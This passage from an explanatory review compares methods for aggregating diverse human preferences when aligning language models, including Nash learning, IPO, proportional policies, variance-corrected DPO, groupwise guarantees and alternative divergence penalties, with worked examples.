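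Nash learning can miss the response with the highest average utility even though its worst-case ratio is low. In the example with three lengths of summary, medium summaries have the lowest average utility, but Nash learning without a penalty always produces them because they are the Condorcet winner.

Finding the equilibrium for a language model takes more work than training against a fixed reward, because the best policy depends on the opponent. In Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, the policy writes one response and an opponent, which is a blend of the current policy and the starting model, writes the other. The reward is the preference model's estimated probability that the policy's response wins. They tested this on one task, summarising text, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge.

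*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't train the policy. The method samples $N$ responses to a prompt from the reference model, compares them with one another and computes an equilibrium over them. The number of comparisons grows with $N^2$, so a single answer can take a lot of computation. With 100 responses, there are 4,950 different pairs to compare.

### IPO: the win rate against a fixed opponent

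Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, also maximises a win rate, but its opponent is the comparison distribution $D$ rather than another policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Shirali and colleagues observe that this makes Borda count itself the objective. RLHF's fitted reward ranks responses in the same order but with different gaps between them. The coefficient $\tau$ plays the same role as $\beta$, but their values aren't comparable because $\tau$ trades divergence against win probability instead of reward.

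Like DPO, IPO trains the policy directly on ordinary comparisons. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\rho$ is again the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The squared error gives each comparison a finite target. With only two responses and a win rate of $P$, the best policy changes their log-odds by $(P-\tfrac{1}{2})/\tau$. If every rater prefers the same response and $\tau$ is 0.1, the change is 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148. DPO would keep widening the gap forever.

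With two responses, IPO and Nash learning with a KL penalty have the same optimum, but a third response can separate them. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes the penalised Nash game by subtracting $\tau$ times each player's own divergence from its payoff and adding $\tau$ times the opponent's. If we hold the opponent fixed, this is the usual KL-regularised objective with the win rate as the reward, so the equilibrium satisfies

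$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\,\succ\,\pi^*)/\tau}$$

IPO's optimum has the same form, with $D$ in place of $\pi^*$ in the exponent. The table compares the optima on the original X, Y, Z example, with evenly spread comparisons and $\tau = 0.1$.

| Policy | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| IPO | 46% | 53% | 1% |
| Nash learning | 76% | 20% | 4% |

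Y has a high Borda count because of its wins over Z. In the Nash game, the opponent rarely produces Z, so those wins carry little weight. IPO fixes DPO's response to unanimous labels without requiring more data, but like Borda count, it still depends on what developers chose to compare.

According to Munos and colleagues, IPO trained online, on fresh samples from the current policy, also approximates the Nash equilibrium that Nash learning targets. The 2024 paper on online preference optimisation suggests that mixing in the original data distribution may also help, and describes a version of Nash learning with a setting that moves between the two.

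### Giving each first choice its share

When the KL penalty is weak, Nash learning, like RLHF, gives nearly all the probability to a response that only a narrow majority prefers. Kim and colleagues instead want the probability of each response to reflect the share of raters who rank it first.

Pairwise comparisons don't reveal that share, but they limit it. Anyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every rival, so the share can't exceed the response's lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues give each response a probability proportional to this limit:

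$$\pi(y) = \frac{u(y)}{\sum_{y'} u(y')}, \qquad u(y) = \min_{y'\neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

In the cycle, the lowest win rates are 40% for X, 35% for Y and 25% for Z. They add up to 100%, so the policy's probabilities exactly match the shares of first choices.

The match is worse when the limits are loose. Suppose half the raters rank three responses a, c, b and the other half rank them b, c, a. Every pair splits evenly, so the policy gives each response a third of the time, although no rater ranks c first. The same comparisons could also arise if a third of the raters ranked each response first. In the original example, a and b each get a third instead of a half, which is two thirds of their share of first choices. In general, every response gets at least its share of first choices divided by the sum of the limits, and developers can calculate that sum from the data.

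The method also limits tactical voting. If supporters of a response make up a share $w$ of the raters, they cannot raise its probability above $(1+w)/2$ by misreporting their preferences.

However, the policy often gives responses that most people don't prefer. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee some degree of proportionality and also always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, their policy beat a uniformly random choice 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. It gave every film a probability of at least 0.49 times the share of people who ranked it first, while the other two methods gave some people's favourites zero probability.

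Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using GPT-4.1 to label the preferences of simulated groups. When the groups differed in the style they liked, their model gave every group at least 50% of its share, compared with 38% for DPO, and had almost the same win rate as DPO. When the groups differed in expertise, the figures were 14% for their model and 13% for DPO. They say that errors in GPT-4.1's classifications may hide part of the effect.

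Proportionality also ignores how much each response matters to people. In the college example, 20% of users want information about the Pell Grant, so a proportional policy would include it in 20% of answers, and a student who needs it would miss it four times out of five. The average utility would be 0.64, which is better than leaving the information out but far below the 3.2 from always including it.

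### Two judgements from one rater

Another approach keeps average utility as the goal and asks raters for the information that anonymous comparisons lack. To correct DPO's treatment of the win rate as $\sigma$ of the average utility gap, Shirali and colleagues add the next useful term in the Taylor expansion:

$$P(a \succ b) \approx \sigma(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V$$

Here $h$ is the average utility gap, which in DPO is the difference between two implicit rewards, and $V$ is the variance of that gap across raters. The second derivative $\sigma''$ is negative when $h$ is positive, so variation between raters moves the predicted win rate toward 50%.

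In the earlier population, where half the raters value a 4 points above b and half are indifferent, the variance is 4. The correction lowers the predicted win rate of a from 88% to 72%, close to the true 74%. The average gap is 2. From the true win rate, DPO's formula gives an estimate of about 1, while the corrected formula gives about 2.1 if it uses the right variance.

Estimating the variance requires pairs of judgements by the same person. In this population, a randomly chosen rater who judged the pair twice would pick option a both times 61% of the time. Two different raters would both pick it only 55% of the time. The difference shows how much raters vary. Raters don't have to judge the same pair twice, because Shirali and colleagues train a second network to predict joint choices from any two judgements by one person.

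They tried the correction in a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of rater, but not on a language model. DPO favoured a compromise, while the policy with the highest average utility favoured responses on either side of it. The corrected method also favoured those responses, and a stronger correction than the theory calls for worked even better. The correction is an approximation, so even unlimited data wouldn't guarantee the right policy.

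Other signals might also help. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that asking raters to pick the best of three options can reveal more about a population than pairwise questions, and that the time a rater takes to choose gives information about how strong the preference is.

### Why a consistent loss discards disagreement

With still more information, direct training can recover the policy with the highest average utility. Suppose there are a known number of equally common rater types, and one rater of each type judges every pair. Shirali and colleagues keep only the pairs on which all the types agree. If $\Delta_u$ is the utility gap for type $u$, the odds of a unanimous vote for a rather than b are

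$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

The logarithm of these odds is the sum of the gaps, so dividing it by the number of types gives the average gap. In the example, the type with a strong view picks response *a* 98.2% of the time and the indifferent type picks it half the time. Both pick *a* 49.1% of the time, and both pick *b* 0.9% of the time. The log of the ratio of these percentages is 4, and dividing by the two types gives 2, the true average gap. Shirali and colleagues build this into DPO by multiplying the implicit reward gap by the number of types.

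The method discards every pair on which the types disagree, which is half the data in the example. The discarded share grows quickly with the number of types. Ten indifferent types would agree on only about one pair in 500.

Shirali and colleagues consider losses that depend on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. They prove that if there are more than three types and they follow the Bradley–Terry model, any such loss that reliably finds the best policy must ignore pairs with disagreement.

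In their Llama-3-8B experiment, the agreement-only loss accounts for the gain of about four percentage points in agreement with the average reward, both for reward models and for direct alignment. But they redrew the votes for each pair until all three simulated types of rater agreed, so the experiment avoids the loss's main drawback, which is having to discard pairs on which raters disagree.

One proposal for using all the data is to train a separate reward model for each type of rater, average the rewards, and use the average to relabel the comparisons for DPO. This loses the simplicity of training directly on the comparisons, and developers must know each rater's type.

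### Several rewards instead of one

Developers can also keep the disagreement instead of averaging it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern et al., 2025) describes a method that fits a small set of weighted reward functions. The set is calibrated if the weighted share of functions that score one response above another matches the share of people who prefer that response.

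For the original X, Y, Z population, two rewards together can reproduce all three win rates exactly, which no single reward can do. One reward ranks the responses X > Y > Z and has a weight of 60%, and the other ranks them Y > Z > X and has a weight of 40%.

This method needs no information about who made each judgement, unlike methods that first sort raters into groups. But its rewards may not correspond to real groups, because populations with different rankings can produce the same win rates. A calibrated set of rewards also doesn't measure how strong people's preferences are.

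A set of rewards also does not determine which response a user should get. The options Halpern and colleagues list include showing several answers, writing a consensus statement, letting the user choose a policy, and sampling a policy at random each time. Random sampling keeps variety across the population, but a user may get an answer that suits somebody else.

### Guarantees for each group

If the system knows something about the user, it can do better than any single policy. In the college example, including the grant information only for low-income students raises the average utility from 3.2 to 4, because the other users avoid the nuisance.

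Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to groups of users that developers name in advance. A user may belong to several groups. The aim is a policy that no fixed distribution over responses would beat, on average, by more than a small margin within any group. With enough data, each group then gets the distortion bound that ordinary Nash learning guarantees only for the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the KL limit allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

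The algorithm keeps a separate response distribution and a weight for each group. A user gets a weighted mixture of the distributions for their groups. After each comparison, the algorithm shifts those distributions toward the winning response and gives more weight to the groups whose distributions did well against the mixture. Each person needs to supply only one comparison, but the system must know their groups during both training and use. The total number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to group size, so a group with 1% of users requires ten times as many as a group with 10%.

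Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person and to measure satisfaction. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 took on various personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-off group, where lower is better.

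| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Same algorithm with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Equal probability for every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, choosing at random served the worst-off group better than Nash learning did. Nash learning raised average satisfaction in the population but lowered it in several groups.

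The simulated raters in these tests always chose the option they rated higher, a case the theoretical guarantees don't cover. The advantage remained when the raters chose less consistently. At an eta of 4, the coffee figures were 1.09 for the groupwise method and 1.27 for Nash learning. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, and they trained no language model. The algorithm stores a probability for every option, which is easy for four coffees but impossible for every text a model could write.

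### A chi-squared penalty

The remaining proposals keep the pooled reward and change the penalty. To make rare responses more expensive to amplify, Huang and colleagues (2024) add a chi-squared divergence, which grows with the probability ratio itself rather than its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

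For a response that the reference model gives once in 10,000 times, the two divergences are:

| New probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.036 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 50 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 5,000 |

This method makes a small change to DPO, replacing the implicit reward $\beta\log\rho$ with $\beta(\rho + \log\rho)$. For large rewards, a response's probability therefore grows roughly in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially.

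In the earlier example of over-optimisation, adding the chi-squared term at a beta of 0.1 cuts the share of flawed responses from 81.5% to 0.1% and raises the average true value from −2.26 to nearly 1. Huang and colleagues also prove that their method can compete with a good policy when the data cover that policy's responses, even if they don't cover everything that training might produce.

The chi-squared term limits good rare responses just as strongly. Suppose the reference model gives an excellent answer once in 10,000 times, and that answer's reward is 1 point higher than any other response's. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy gives it 69% of the time under the KL penalty alone, but only 0.09% of the time when the chi-squared term is added. The method needs no extra data, but the policy has to stay close to what the reference model already does well.

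Adding the chi-squared term does not help with disagreement among raters either, and Gölz and colleagues list this method among those that do not account for it. The ratios of trained to reference probability still follow the Borda order, since $\rho + \log\rho$ rises with $\rho$. Minority answers still nearly vanish, because the chi-squared term heavily penalises amplifying a rare response but not dropping a common one. If 80% of raters prefer one of two equally common answers, the other ends up with a probability of about seven in a million at a beta of 0.1, compared with one in a million under the KL penalty alone.

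### Separating variety from closeness

Slocum and colleagues' proposal to weight the two parts of the KL penalty separately also has an exact optimum. With a weight of $a$ on entropy and $b$ on closeness to the reference model, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,b/a}\; e^{r(y)/a}$$

Setting both weights to beta gives the standard formula. In the 80% example, setting $a$ to 1 makes the policy give the majority's answer 80% of the time. The value of $b$ has no effect here because the reference model favours neither answer. Developers can therefore preserve the minority's answer while keeping $b$ at 0.1, which gives the reference model no more influence relative to the reward than before. The method uses the same comparisons as RLHF or DPO.

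It provides less protection against bad text. When $a$ is larger than $b$, the exponent $b/a$ flattens the reference distribution. At $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, a nonsensical string that was $10^{30}$ times less likely than a sensible one becomes only 1,000 times less likely, and there are vastly more nonsensical strings than sensible ones. The extreme case is $b = 0$, the pure entropy bonus that made Xiao and colleagues' model unreadable. The weaker protection may be another reason, besides noisy data, why Slocum and colleagues' method worked best at intermediate settings.
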